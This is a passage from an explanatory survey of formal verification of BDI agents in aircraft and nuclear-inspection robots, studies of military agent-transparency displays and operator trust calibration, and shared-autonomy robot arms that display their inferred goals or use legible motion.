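Turning right isn't part of the property. Webster and colleagues consider the property adequate because entering the emergency phase makes the route planner calculate a path that turns right. Because changing phase is the only thing the Executive can do about another aircraft, they use the same formula for two more rules: a commander must take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and aircraft must not fly dangerously close together. This is reasonable, but all three rules then depend on a planner that the model checker did not examine.

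The check found a real error in how the Executive handled fuel readings. One property required the Executive to eventually delete each belief about its fuel level, so that an old reading could not remain beside a new one. The checker reported a violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds, because the Executive received a fuel reading at three points in the mission but deleted the belief at only two of them. It could therefore have held two different fuel levels at once and approved a route for which it had too little fuel. Flight simulations had missed this because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel. Webster and colleagues added the missing deletion and ran the check again, which took 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds, covered 365 states and found no errors.

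A display of beliefs might also have shown the two fuel levels, but only on a flight where they occurred together and someone was watching the display. The checker found the error without such a flight.

Rules that involve distances are harder to check. Aircraft must keep at least 500 feet away from people, vehicles and structures, and Webster and colleagues apply the same limit to other aircraft. One version of this property is

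$$\Box\,\neg B(\text{exec}, \text{separationUnsafe})$$

which means that the Executive never believes that the separation is unsafe. An aircraft with no sensors at all would also satisfy this formula. To give it some force, Webster and colleagues built a simple model of the airspace in which the Executive acquires this belief if the true distance falls below 500 feet. The property held in a head-on encounter for every sensor range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre.

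Webster and colleagues then compared the model with a more realistic flight simulator. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the two aircraft stayed 1,129 feet apart in the model but only 820 feet apart in the simulator, partly because the modelled aircraft changed direction instantly. When they gave it a realistic rate of turn, the separation in the model fell to 929 feet, and the property still held across the whole range. The model still overestimated the separation by 109 feet, which is an error on the unsafe side, but both distances are well above 500 feet.

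However, a more realistic model can leave some cases untested. In the simple version of the check, the sensor either reports another aircraft or doesn't, and the checker tries both. In a detailed model of the airspace, the other aircraft might never approach head-on, so the checker would never test how the Executive responds. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different levels of detail.

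### From a correct decision to a safe flight

Dennis and colleagues say that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not the effects of those decisions in the world. Rosie's decision to bring a new picture tube would have passed model checking, because it was sensible given Rosie's belief that the old one had burned out. Similarly, the proof about collisions doesn't cover aircraft that the sensor misses, or show that the flight controls will carry out the turn.

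Passengers and people on the ground may care about collisions rather than an agent's beliefs. But Dennis and colleagues argue that nobody can prove with certainty what a system will bring about in the real world, and that any proof that appears to do so rests on hidden assumptions. In many of the systems they have in mind, engineers already trust the controls but don't yet know whether the agent will decide as a human operator would with the same information. The argument is reasonable, but it leaves the case for safety only as strong as the evidence about everything the proof doesn't cover.

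Webster and colleagues propose collecting that evidence separately. Engineers can analyse the control system with methods suited to it, then combine the results with the proof about the agent by ordinary logical deduction. Simulation and testing can show whether the assumptions are realistic, as the comparison of distances did. For unreliable sensors, they point to *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011), which uses probabilities.

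Testing the components cannot reveal that the researchers proved the wrong property. Webster and colleagues assume that they know the requirements and have translated them into logic correctly, and suggest methods from requirements engineering could help. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) proposes translating formal properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can compare them with what they wanted. For example, someone who read "if the plan has no steps left, report success" might well ask about the broken sensor.

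The checker could have faults too, so regulators would have to approve it before accepting its results. Webster and colleagues note that the newer aviation software standard, DO-178C, gives formal methods more attention than its predecessor did. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) sets out a roadmap towards regulatory guidelines, with tasks for researchers, engineers and regulators.

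In *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems*, Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2024) define one agent as trusting another with a task if it can verify that the other has the ability and knowledge to do the task, and if the other intends to do it. Their example is a delivery vehicle with an excellent record and a nearly empty battery, whose present state matters more for the next delivery than its record does. They add that finding out an AI system's intentions remains an open problem. For a BDI agent, this largely means reading the store. But the store holds only a belief about the battery, so verifying the vehicle's ability still requires evidence from outside the program.

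### A verified agent in a nuclear store

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applied these ideas to a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. Unverified conventional software drives the robot, and a separate BDI agent watches for obstacles and can override that software. The agent has a single plan: if it believes the robot is too close to something, it sends a stop command and adds the belief that the robot has stopped.

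The safety requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. Benjumea and colleagues used AJPF to check the property

$$\Box\,(B\,\text{too\_close} \Rightarrow \Diamond\,B\,\text{stopped})$$

which means that if the agent believes it is too close, it will eventually believe it has stopped. The requirement's "immediately" has become "eventually", because AJPF cannot express time limits. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a check of the timing to future work.

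The belief on the right-hand side is also weak evidence that the robot has stopped. The agent adds it in the step after it sends the command, whether or not the wheels have stopped. A belief from a wheel sensor would make the property more informative.

In the printed code, the simulated environment used for the check supplies only one percept, "stopped", at random. Unless other code supplies "too close", the agent never acquires that belief during the check, and the property holds only because the situation never arises. The plan is so short that the property would almost certainly hold even if the agent did acquire the belief. In a larger program, though, the same oversight could make a proof worthless, so anyone who relies on such a proof should look at which percepts the checker supplied.

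Benjumea and colleagues did more than Webster and colleagues to connect the decision with the motors. A small relay program passes speed commands from the driving software to the wheels. They modelled its logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it sends only zero-speed commands after a request to stop and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. The relay is written in Python, so the proof applies to it only if the Dafny model matches the Python code.

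They also tested the complete robot. In a simulated waste store, the driving software repeatedly took the robot too close to obstacles and the agent stopped it. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was moving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit. These tests provide evidence about the wheels, which the proof does not, but only for the situations the researchers tried.

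The agent and the driving software share one laser scanner, so neither can detect an obstacle that the scanner misses. Benjumea and colleagues want to give the safety system its own sensors and computer. They also point out that stopping is not always safe, for example if the robot stops beside a hazard.

The method works best where people can specify in advance what the agent must never do. Benjumea and colleagues think this is often possible in the nuclear industry, where operations are tightly constrained, but not in every field. *AgentSPEX* (2026) extends part of the idea to agents built on language models by writing their steps and branches in an explicit file that software can check. It demonstrates this on a module that extracts a single citation.

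## Military team displays: showing plans, reasons and forecasts

A model checker can prove that an unmanned aircraft will make the right decision given its beliefs, but that does not help when the aircraft lacks a fact that a person has. For instance, an operator who knows that the commander has just changed the purpose of a mission may be right to reject a plan that makes sense given the software's information. Since the mid-2010s, military researchers have tested whether displays of an agent's plans, reasons and forecasts help operators reject such plans without rejecting good ones.

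### The SAT model

Many of these displays follow the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. Transparency here means how well a person can see what an agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen.

The SAT model draws on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Endsley divides it into perception, comprehension and projection. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, illustrates these with a military pilot. The pilot perceives enemy aircraft flying close together, comprehends what their position indicates about their aims, and projects how likely they are to attack. The model specifies what an agent must display so that a person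 can understand the agent in the same three ways.

| SAT level | What the agent displays | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals, intentions and plans | Perception |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including the constraints and trade-offs it considered | Comprehension |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, the chance of success, and uncertainty | Projection |

The BDI framework supplies much of the content. Desires and intentions belong to level 1 of the model, but beliefs can belong to different levels. A robot's belief about where it is would count as level 1, and a belief that explains why it chose a route as level 2.

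The model also uses the three kinds of information that Lee and See thought people need for calibrated trust. Purpose appears at level 1 as the current goal, and process at levels 1 and 2. Performance is split between level 1, which covers the agent's current performance, and level 3, which covers the likelihood of error and past performance. The model therefore includes the track record that Rosie's screen lacked, but the displays that Bhaskara describes show forecasts for the current task and not the agent's record.

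Endsley's stages build on one another, but the SAT levels are independent. In an emergency, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, explain how level 2 could improve a decision. Suppose an agent's plan takes account of three constraints, but the operator has an intelligence report showing that one doesn't matter. An operator who can see the constraints can tell the agent to ignore that one, while an operator who sees only the plan may never realise that a better plan exists. Their 2018 version of the model therefore has the person share goals, reasons and forecasts with the agent too.

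### Choosing between two plans

IMPACT is a US Department of Defense project on managing several unmanned vehicles at once. The operator chooses a "play", a template for a job such as searching a road with aircraft and ground vehicles. An agent can recommend which play to use.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea on students who acted as operators. For each mission, the agent recommended a Plan A and offered a Plan B as a backup, and the student chose one. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because the agent lacked some information. The student had received messages beforehand about such things as the commander's intent, and had to work out which of them mattered.

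Every student did eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plan, such as a sector search by boat. The second added the agent's reasons, with text about the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities and a chart whose wedges represented these factors. The third added forecasts and their uncertainty, such as a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed, and a see-through wedge on the chart. Bhaskara reports the rates for the second and third displays and the size of each improvement, so the rates for the first can be calculated.

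| Display | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Reasons added | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Forecasts and uncertainty added | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The last column is an average of the other two, weighted by the ratio of five good plans to three bad ones. Students who saw only the plan did slightly better than the 62.5% they would have scored by always accepting Plan A.

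Two different things could produce such gains. Students might have become better at telling good plans from bad ones, or they might simply have become more or less willing to agree. Signal detection theory separates the two:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

*H* is the share of good plans that people accept, *F* is the share of bad plans they accept, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, is zero for someone who accepts good and bad plans equally often. Bias, *c*, is negative for someone who leans towards accepting plans.

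Applied to the average rates above, the formulas give a sensitivity of 0.8 for the plan alone, 1.6 with reasons, and 2.1 with reasons and uncertainty. The corresponding biases are −0.29, −0.34 and −0.17. Adding reasons made students much better at telling good plans from bad ones. Adding uncertainty improved this further and made them less inclined to agree. They did not reject more good plans, as they would have if the uncertainty had only made them suspicious. This is the kind of calibration Lee and See recommend, and it is the best result in this line of research.

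Trust showed a similar but less consistent pattern. Mercado and colleagues asked separately about trust in the agent's analysis of information and trust in its suggestions. Trust in the analysis did not differ between displays, but trust in the suggestions was higher with the fullest display than with the plainest. The middle display did not differ significantly from either on this second measure.

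Mercado and colleagues had expected trust in the analysis to stay the same, because everything on the display was accurate. The agent's only error was leaving something out. The experiment therefore shows that people can use an accurate display to notice what an agent has missed, but not whether they would notice that one of the agent's beliefs was false.

### Uncertainty on its own

The earlier study's third display added forecasts and uncertainty together. In a follow-up, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) added them separately. Their plainest display already included the agent's reasons. The second added forecasts, such as which vehicle would arrive first, and the third added uncertainty. They also moved this information to a panel below the map, with text and sliding bars.

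Each statement of uncertainty named something the agent did not know, such as how long a search would take, and the assumption the agent had made about it. For the search, the agent assumed that the vehicles would find the man quickly.

Students again made the best decisions with the fullest display, accepting more good plans and rejecting more bad ones than when they saw reasons alone. Because that display added two things to the reasons, forecasts may account for part of the improvement.

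Students made their best decisions when the interface showed uncertainty, but they found that version the least usable. They trusted the agent's suggestions most when they saw forecasts without uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an early report on this interface, also describes better performance but lower usability with uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies of SAT displays, reports that trust stopped rising once uncertainty was shown. A designer who relied on the questionnaires would probably remove the uncertainty.

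### A reason that lowered trust

RoboLeader, another agent in the same research programme, recommends route changes to a person guiding a convoy. Earlier work had found that people accepted its recommendations too readily when it had a lot of autonomy. Julia Wright and colleagues tested whether giving reasons for the recommendations would reduce this. While guiding the convoy, their participants also had to answer radio messages and watch for threats.

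Some participants saw only that RoboLeader recommended a new route. Others also saw the reason, such as dense fog. A third group saw the reason and how long ago the report had arrived, such as one hour.

Bhaskara's review covers the first of two experiments, in which people had no other information about the new route. Those who saw only the reason accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations than either of the other groups. They also trusted RoboLeader least, significantly less than those who saw both the reason and the time of the report. Giving a reason improved decisions here by making people more critical, and choosing the display that produced the most trust would have been a mistake.

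Adding the time of each report removed the benefit. Chen and colleagues suspect that people found the times hard to interpret. An hour-old report of fog could mean that the fog has cleared or that it has settled in. BDI displays could have the same problem, because programs can store details about each belief, and showing all of them may make the important ones less useful.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Showing them the reason then helped little, and it appeared to worsen the decisions of people whose questionnaire answers suggested they tended to rely on automation uncritically. Perhaps these people stopped checking because they had been given a reason, though the experiment could not establish that.

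### A robot that carries supplies

The Autonomous Squad Member is a small ground robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Its software weighs competing motives, such as completing the mission and saving resources, and chooses an action such as moving forward or seeking cover. In the experiments, people monitored a simulated version through a display.

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports the first study, which divided 45 college students into three groups. All three groups watched an icon of the robot move along a set path. One group saw the robot's current status. The second also saw the map regions that would help or hinder the robot, and the third saw all of this plus forecasts and uncertainty. The students answered questions about what the robot was doing.

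More information did not produce significantly better answers. Trust rose during the experiment only in the group that saw status and reasoning. Boyce and colleagues concluded that such displays could improve soldiers' trust and situation awareness. Their results provide no evidence that awareness improved, although with about 15 students per group they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

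Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues then gave every participant all four versions of an improved display, in varying order. Participants also had to watch for threats around them.

| Display | What it added |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | The robot's surroundings as it perceived them, what it took its squad to be doing, its resources and its goal |
| Levels 1 and 2 | The main motive behind its current plan, such as saving time |
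| Levels 1 to 3 | Predicted use of resources and arrival time |
| Levels 1 to 3 with uncertainty | Faint blocks and blurred areas for uncertain forecasts and locations |

When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and the participant answered questions about the robot's state, its reasoning and what would happen next. Answers about its state did not differ between displays. Participants predicted the robot's future better with the third display, which included forecasts, than with either of the first two. They also understood its reasoning better with the third display than with the second, although both showed its motive. Seeing a forecast that the robot will run low on power may make it clearer why saving power matters.

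These effects were modest. The choice of display accounted for about 6% of the variation in answers about reasoning and 10% of the variation in trust. Trust was significantly higher with the third display than with the first two. Adding uncertainty to the display improved neither understanding nor trust.

The difference from IMPACT probably comes from the task. IMPACT's operators had to decide whether to go along with the agent, so it mattered to them that a forecast might be wrong. The people watching the squad robot had no such decision to make, so the robot's higher trust scores provide no evidence about calibration.

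### Six displays in a missile game

Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey tested the SAT levels independently at the University of Strathclyde in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2022). They recruited 180 people online to defend cities in a game by shooting down missiles. Only some of the missiles were heading for a city, and drifting clouds sometimes hid missiles from view.

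Each person played alone, with an agent that aimed for them, with a visual explanation, and with both the agent and the explanation. The agent got 20% of its decisions wrong, and the player could take over the controls at any time. Each group of 30 people saw one of six explanations, two for each SAT level. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, between playing alone and playing with an explanation but no agent.

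| Explanation | Level | Change in threats hit | Change in accuracy of hits | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes marking threats and non-threats | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3.25 |
| Numbers giving the order of priority | 1 | +4 | +5 | 3.72 |
| Boxes sized by priority | 2 | +7 | +1 | 4.27 |
| The missiles' paths | 2 | +3 | +5 | 4.75 |
| The agent's planned sequence of targets | 3 | −9 | −1 | 4.05 |
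| A graph of the team's performance | 3 | 0 | +2 | 4.30 |

"Threats hit" is the share of dangerous missiles that the player destroyed. "Accuracy of hits" is the share of destroyed missiles that were dangerous.

The planned sequence is the closest thing here to a display of intentions, and people who saw it hit significantly fewer threats than four of the other five groups. The priority numbers improved both measures of performance, yet people who saw them trusted the agent slightly less, on average, than people who saw the planned sequence. The sequence consists of lines drawn between moving targets, so it may simply have cluttered the screen.

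When the aiming agent was also present, people who saw its planned sequence left it in control for longer than people who saw threat shapes. In their results section, Daronnat and colleagues report, with statistics, that the group with threat shapes also trusted the agent less. They conclude that trust changed independently of reliance, but this seems to rest on a slip in their discussion, where they write that this group trusted the agent more. If the results section is right, showing the plan raised both trust and reliance. Nothing suggests that people used the plan to work out when the agent was wrong.

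The experiment also shows that researchers apply the three levels loosely. The SAT model puts an agent's current plans at level 1, but Daronnat and colleagues treated the planned sequence as level 3, presumably because it shows what comes next. They treated the missiles' paths as level 2, although these are a forecast about the world. Bhaskara found similar inconsistencies among the military studies, where "high transparency" could mean forecasts, uncertainty or the age of a report. Results for a level are therefore of little use, and it is safer to look at what a particular display contained.

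### Displays that contain the agent's mistake

The IMPACT experiment did not test a display that showed false information. The University of Western Australia and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group have run a series of experiments that fill this gap. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest.

Participants had to choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each mission. They compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, weighted differently for each mission. Symbols on the map marked conditions, such as rain, that raised or lowered these scores. A program called the Recommender suggested one vehicle and was right 80% of the time.

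With low transparency, the display showed the importance the Recommender assigned to each factor. With high transparency, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated higher on each factor, and a bar graph of how it had calculated the scores. When the Recommender gave bad advice, it had missed a condition or miscalculated its effect, and the graph contained that mistake. For example, if it had left out the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph.

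This comes close to showing the Recommender's beliefs with perfect fidelity. A participant could catch the mistake by comparing the graph with the map. Rejecting the advice at the first sign of an error would not have worked, because on some missions the Recommender made a small mistake but still picked the right vehicle.

The first experiment had 73 students. High transparency raised the share of good advice they accepted from 88% to 92%. The share of bad advice they rejected fell slightly, but not significantly. Their bias towards agreeing grew from −0.30 to −0.48. Over 100 missions with this Recommender, students would make about three more correct decisions, all when the advice was good. In the second experiment, 88 students also accepted more of the good advice with high transparency, and the share of bad advice they rejected did not change significantly.

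Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these results with four earlier experiments that used the same kind of task. On average, high transparency improved sensitivity because people accepted more good advice, but they were no better at rejecting bad advice. High transparency also raised trust and the bias towards agreeing. It is therefore useful when the main problem is that people reject good advice, but it is a poor safeguard against an agent with false beliefs.

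Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied the reliability of automated advice in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2024). High transparency helped people accept good advice and identify whether the displayed information was accurate, but they did not reject bad advice more often, and their trust did not change. People apparently do not always overrule an agent when they notice that one of its beliefs is false.

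Tatasciore and colleagues think that people prefer to avoid effort, and that some use the advice instead of checking for themselves. In both of their experiments, one condition let participants decide on each mission whether to see the fuller display. They chose it on 39% and 43% of missions, although doing so carried no penalty, and 33 of the 161 students never chose it. Having the choice did not improve their decisions. These results weaken the case for having a household robot give a short explanation and keep its full list of beliefs one tap away.

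Two differences may explain why people rejected more bad plans in the IMPACT experiment but not here. IMPACT's Plan A was wrong almost twice as often as the Recommender, which gave people more reason to check. The fullest IMPACT display also listed specific things the agent was unsure about, while the Recommender's graph showed mistakes with the same certainty as everything else. The two tasks differ in too many other ways for anyone to be sure which of these mattered.

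A general confidence label does not seem to be enough to improve people's decisions. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), some participants also saw whether the automation was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. When it was only somewhat confident, they rejected more bad advice but also accepted less good advice, and overall the label made no difference to how well they decided. People can use such a label to judge how cautious to be, but unlike the notes in IMPACT, it gives them nothing specific to check.

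### Workload and time

Mercado and colleagues found that extra information did not increase operators' workload, although designers often worry that it will overload a busy operator. The studies of RoboLeader and the squad robot also found no increase, and Daronnat and colleagues found no difference in workload among their six explanations. In the experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues pooled, high transparency lowered workload and sped up correct decisions. Most of the experiments in this section measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental effort, time pressure, frustration and similar demands.

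Showing uncertainty did slow people down in the IMPACT follow-up, where they took longer with the fullest display. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Tove Helldin and others in which showing the accuracy and uncertainty of sensors improved target classification but increased workload and decision time. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their own display made people faster because it used icons and graphs, whereas earlier studies mostly used text.

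These findings apply to people who have time to read. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested whether time pressure would weaken the effect of transparency. In later experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues review, transparency did not prevent severe time pressure or additional tasks from harming people's decisions.

### What the reviews find on average

Reviews that describe studies one by one are fairly positive. Bhaskara concluded that displaying an agent's reasoning tends to improve performance, but that adding more information does not reliably help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites three later reviews as evidence that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate. One of them is *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024).

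Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. It may still help in some tasks. If showing an agent's reasons improves decisions in one task and showing its planned sequence of targets harms them in another, the average effect may be close to zero and would not help a designer choose what to display.

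Transparency may also work less well for agents than for simpler machinery. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three plant-control experiments. Operators performed better when they could see what automated components were doing, but this benefit disappeared in the third experiment, in which automation took over whole procedures and had its own agent display. An agent that carries out procedures is much more like a BDI program than an automatic valve is.

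Research from 2025 still measures compliance, which is easy to mistake for calibration. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg told people in advance which features of a situation an imperfect aid used to recommend how ships should avoid a collision. People followed the aid more and performed better. But following a usually correct aid more will improve people's performance even if they have learned nothing about when it is wrong. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, adds that time pressure can also increase people's dependence on AI.

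*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports an extreme mismatch between trust and performance. In one scenario, an unreliable robot earned the highest trust score, 73.2, while the team succeeded at only 33.4% of its tasks. The people were simulated too, and the model matched the strength of effects in earlier human studies for only four of eight groups of influences on trust. The result is not evidence that real people trust unreliable robots most.

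### Displays written by hand

The SAT model borrows its vocabulary from BDI programs, but experimenters mostly designed these displays themselves rather than generating them from a running BDI program. Researchers simulated the agent in the IMPACT experiments so that they could quickly switch it between levels of transparency. The squad robot in Boyce and colleagues' study was an icon on a predefined path. This is a sensible way to control an experiment because every participant sees the same mistakes, but the results provide little evidence about several problems a real BDI display would have.

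Fidelity is the most obvious of these. Researchers who write both the agent's recommendation and the reason for it can make sure the two match, but in a working program they may not, as with the beer robot's refusal message. Nobody in these experiments saw an explanation that misreported the agent's reasoning. Even the faulty graph accurately showed how the Recommender had reached its advice.

The researchers also chose which facts to include. They knew which ones mattered to each mission and could show them in a chart or a short sentence. A BDI program would need rules to pick those facts out of its store, and the kitchen robot's rules would have missed an important one. Good results with a hand-picked reason are therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what an automatic display would achieve.

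Forecasts and uncertainty are even harder to show. A level 3 display would need additional software to predict the effects of the agent's plans. Beliefs in an ordinary BDI store also have no probabilities attached, yet the display that most helped the IMPACT operators reject bad plans included statements of uncertainty.

An agent could list the untested assumptions that its current plan depends on, but only those that somebody had represented in it. For example, an agent that does not represent the commander's intent cannot warn that the intent may have changed.

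A better test would connect a display to a running BDI program and plant a fault in the program, such as the missing update that made the beer robot order five more beers after a delivery. The experimenter could then count how often people stopped unnecessary orders and how often they stopped necessary ones.

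## Robot partners that show what they think the human wants

People in the vehicle experiments could have caught the agent's mistakes by comparing its graph with the map, but they often accepted the bad advice. A robot's belief about what its human partner wants is much easier to check. If a screen shows that a robot arm believes its user wants the cup, the user knows at once whether that is right, without looking anything up. A user who wants the bottle instead can quickly correct the robot by steering towards it.

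The display is also less likely to misrepresent what drives the robot, since the same stored guess about the user's goal both moves the arm and appears on the screen. But these advantages apply only to that guess. The user cannot tell from the display whether the robot has the bottle's position right or whether its grip will hold. The user can also check the guess only if they have decided what they want. In experiments the researchers assign the goals, but a person at breakfast may not have decided yet.

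The robots in this section are not BDI programs. They store a probability for each goal the person might have.

### An arm with two drivers

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied shared autonomy, in which a person and a program steer a robot arm together. Such arms can help people with motor impairments, who would find it tiring to control every movement with a joystick. The program watches the joystick and the view from a camera on the arm, estimates which object the user wants, and adds its own command to the user's:

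$$u = (1 - \alpha)\,u_h + \alpha\,u_r$$

Here $u_h$ is the user's command, $u_r$ is the robot's, and $u$ is what the arm does. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the robot's confidence in its guess.

Suppose the user wants a bottle straight ahead and pushes the stick forward to command 10 cm per second. The robot believes the user wants a cup off to the right, so its own command is 6 cm per second forward and 8 to the right.

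| Robot's weight α | Forward speed | Speed to the right | Angle off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 | 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 | 15° |
| 0.7 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 | 38° |

A mistaken belief therefore pulls the arm much harder when the robot is confident in it. To cancel the pull at α = 0.7 just by pushing back, the user would have to push left at almost 19 cm per second. Getting the robot to drop its belief that the user wants the cup is easier, because both the robot's command and the weight given to that command depend on the belief. But a user who feels the arm drift to the right may not know that this belief is the cause.

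Belsare and colleagues recruited 25 people on a university campus to do two tasks with a robot arm and a game controller. In the shelving task, they put sports drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom one. In the more cluttered sorting task, six objects lay on a table, and people had to put a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can into the right recycling bins, in that order. Everyone did each task with two baselines and four displays, and then picked a favourite.

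| Interface | What the user saw or heard | Favourite for shelving | Favourite for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only (baseline) | No help from the robot and no display | 4% | 8% |
| Silent assistance (baseline) | Help from the robot, but no display | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse visual | A box around the object the robot took to be the target | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | A box, a name and a confidence score for every candidate | 52% | 16% |
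| Sparse auditory | The name of the target, spoken when the guess changed | 12% | 16% |
| Rich auditory | The name and confidence of every candidate above 40% | 0% | 8% |

The same program inferred the target in the last five rows, so any differences between them came from the display and how people responded to it.

### What the displays changed

Because the researchers knew each target, they could measure alignment, the share of the time that the robot's guess was right. In both tasks, all four displays raised alignment above its level with silent assistance, and they did not differ significantly from one another. The program had not changed, so people must have steered differently once they could see or hear what the robot believed, which made its beliefs more accurate. Rosie's screen could not have improved a belief about the picture tube in this way, however carefully the technician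 read it.

The study also recorded fewer "corrective inputs" with every display. The name is a little misleading, because Belsare and colleagues counted how often the robot's guess switched during a trial, not what the user did with the stick. A robot that kept the same wrong guess throughout would have scored zero. But the guesses were also right more often, so fewer switches probably mean that the user and the robot settled on a target sooner. The study gives no completion times, so it doesn't show whether people finished the tasks faster.

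The displays affected trust less consistently. In the sorting task, the single box raised average trust from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.033 after correction for multiple tests), but no other display raised it significantly. In the shelving task no display did, although the single box came closest, with a rise from 4.40 to 5.28. When asked to compare them directly, people said they trusted the robot more with visual feedback than with spoken feedback. All four displays made the robot right more often, so trust did not simply follow the robot's accuracy. With only 25 people, though, the study could easily have missed smaller increases.

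Thirteen people preferred the full belief display for shelving, but only four preferred it for sorting, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. One participant liked seeing the confidence scores in the shelving task but did not look at them in the sorting task. The volunteers in the kitchen survey also rated a few key facts above a longer list of beliefs, but here the same people wanted the longer list in one task and not in the other. Clutter made the full list harder to read just when the robot had more candidates to confuse.

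The single box was enough for correcting the robot. A user who wants the bottle and sees a box around the cup knows that the guess is wrong, and learning that the robot was 60% sure adds little. The confidence score would matter more to someone deciding whether to let go of the stick.

### Movement as a display

A robot can also show its goal by the way it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of movement that people tend to confuse, and shows that they can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

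The conflict follows from a model of the observer in Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. The observer assumes that the robot moves efficiently and asks, for each possible goal, how wasteful the movement so far would be. If all goals are equally likely at the start, a simplified version of the model is

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto e^{-d_G}, \qquad d_G = C + V_G(\text{now}) - V_G(\text{start})$$

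*C* is the cost of the path so far, and $V_G$ is the cost of the cheapest path from a given point to goal *G*. So $d_G$ is the detour the robot would be making if *G* were its goal.

Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart, 60 cm in front of the robot's hand, and the robot is reaching for the right-hand one. The cost is the length of the path in units of 10 cm. The table compares two routes once the hand has moved 30 cm forward.

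| Route | Detour if the goal is the right cup | Detour if the goal is the left cup | Probability of the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the cup | 0 | 0.31 | 58% |
| Swinging 20 cm out to the right | 0.69 | 1.77 | 75% |

Halfway along the straight route, the observer can still do little better than guess the robot's goal. The wide route is 11% longer and looks odd to anyone who already knows the goal, but it makes the goal much clearer to someone who doesn't. However, in *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), people became less confident about the robot's intent when it exaggerated its motion too much.

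Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested three kinds of robot motion with 18 people who prepared tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Legible motion led to more fluent teamwork than predictable motion. People also rated the legible motion as more predictable, apparently because they found it easier to work with. The third kind, which only reached the cup and avoided collisions, did worst, and some people thought the robot was trying to deceive them. The researchers had picked the least legible of several such paths, which put ordinary motion planning at a disadvantage.

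The robot in the tea task revealed its own goal, while *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to reveal a robot's belief about its user's goal. The program favours movements that would be much more probable if the user wanted the inferred object than if the user wanted any other. In a simulation with two targets close together, 20 people steered a dot with the robot's help. Halfway through each trial, the simulation paused and they said which target they thought the robot had inferred. They were right in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, barely better than guessing, and in 96% and 99% with two strengths of legible motion.

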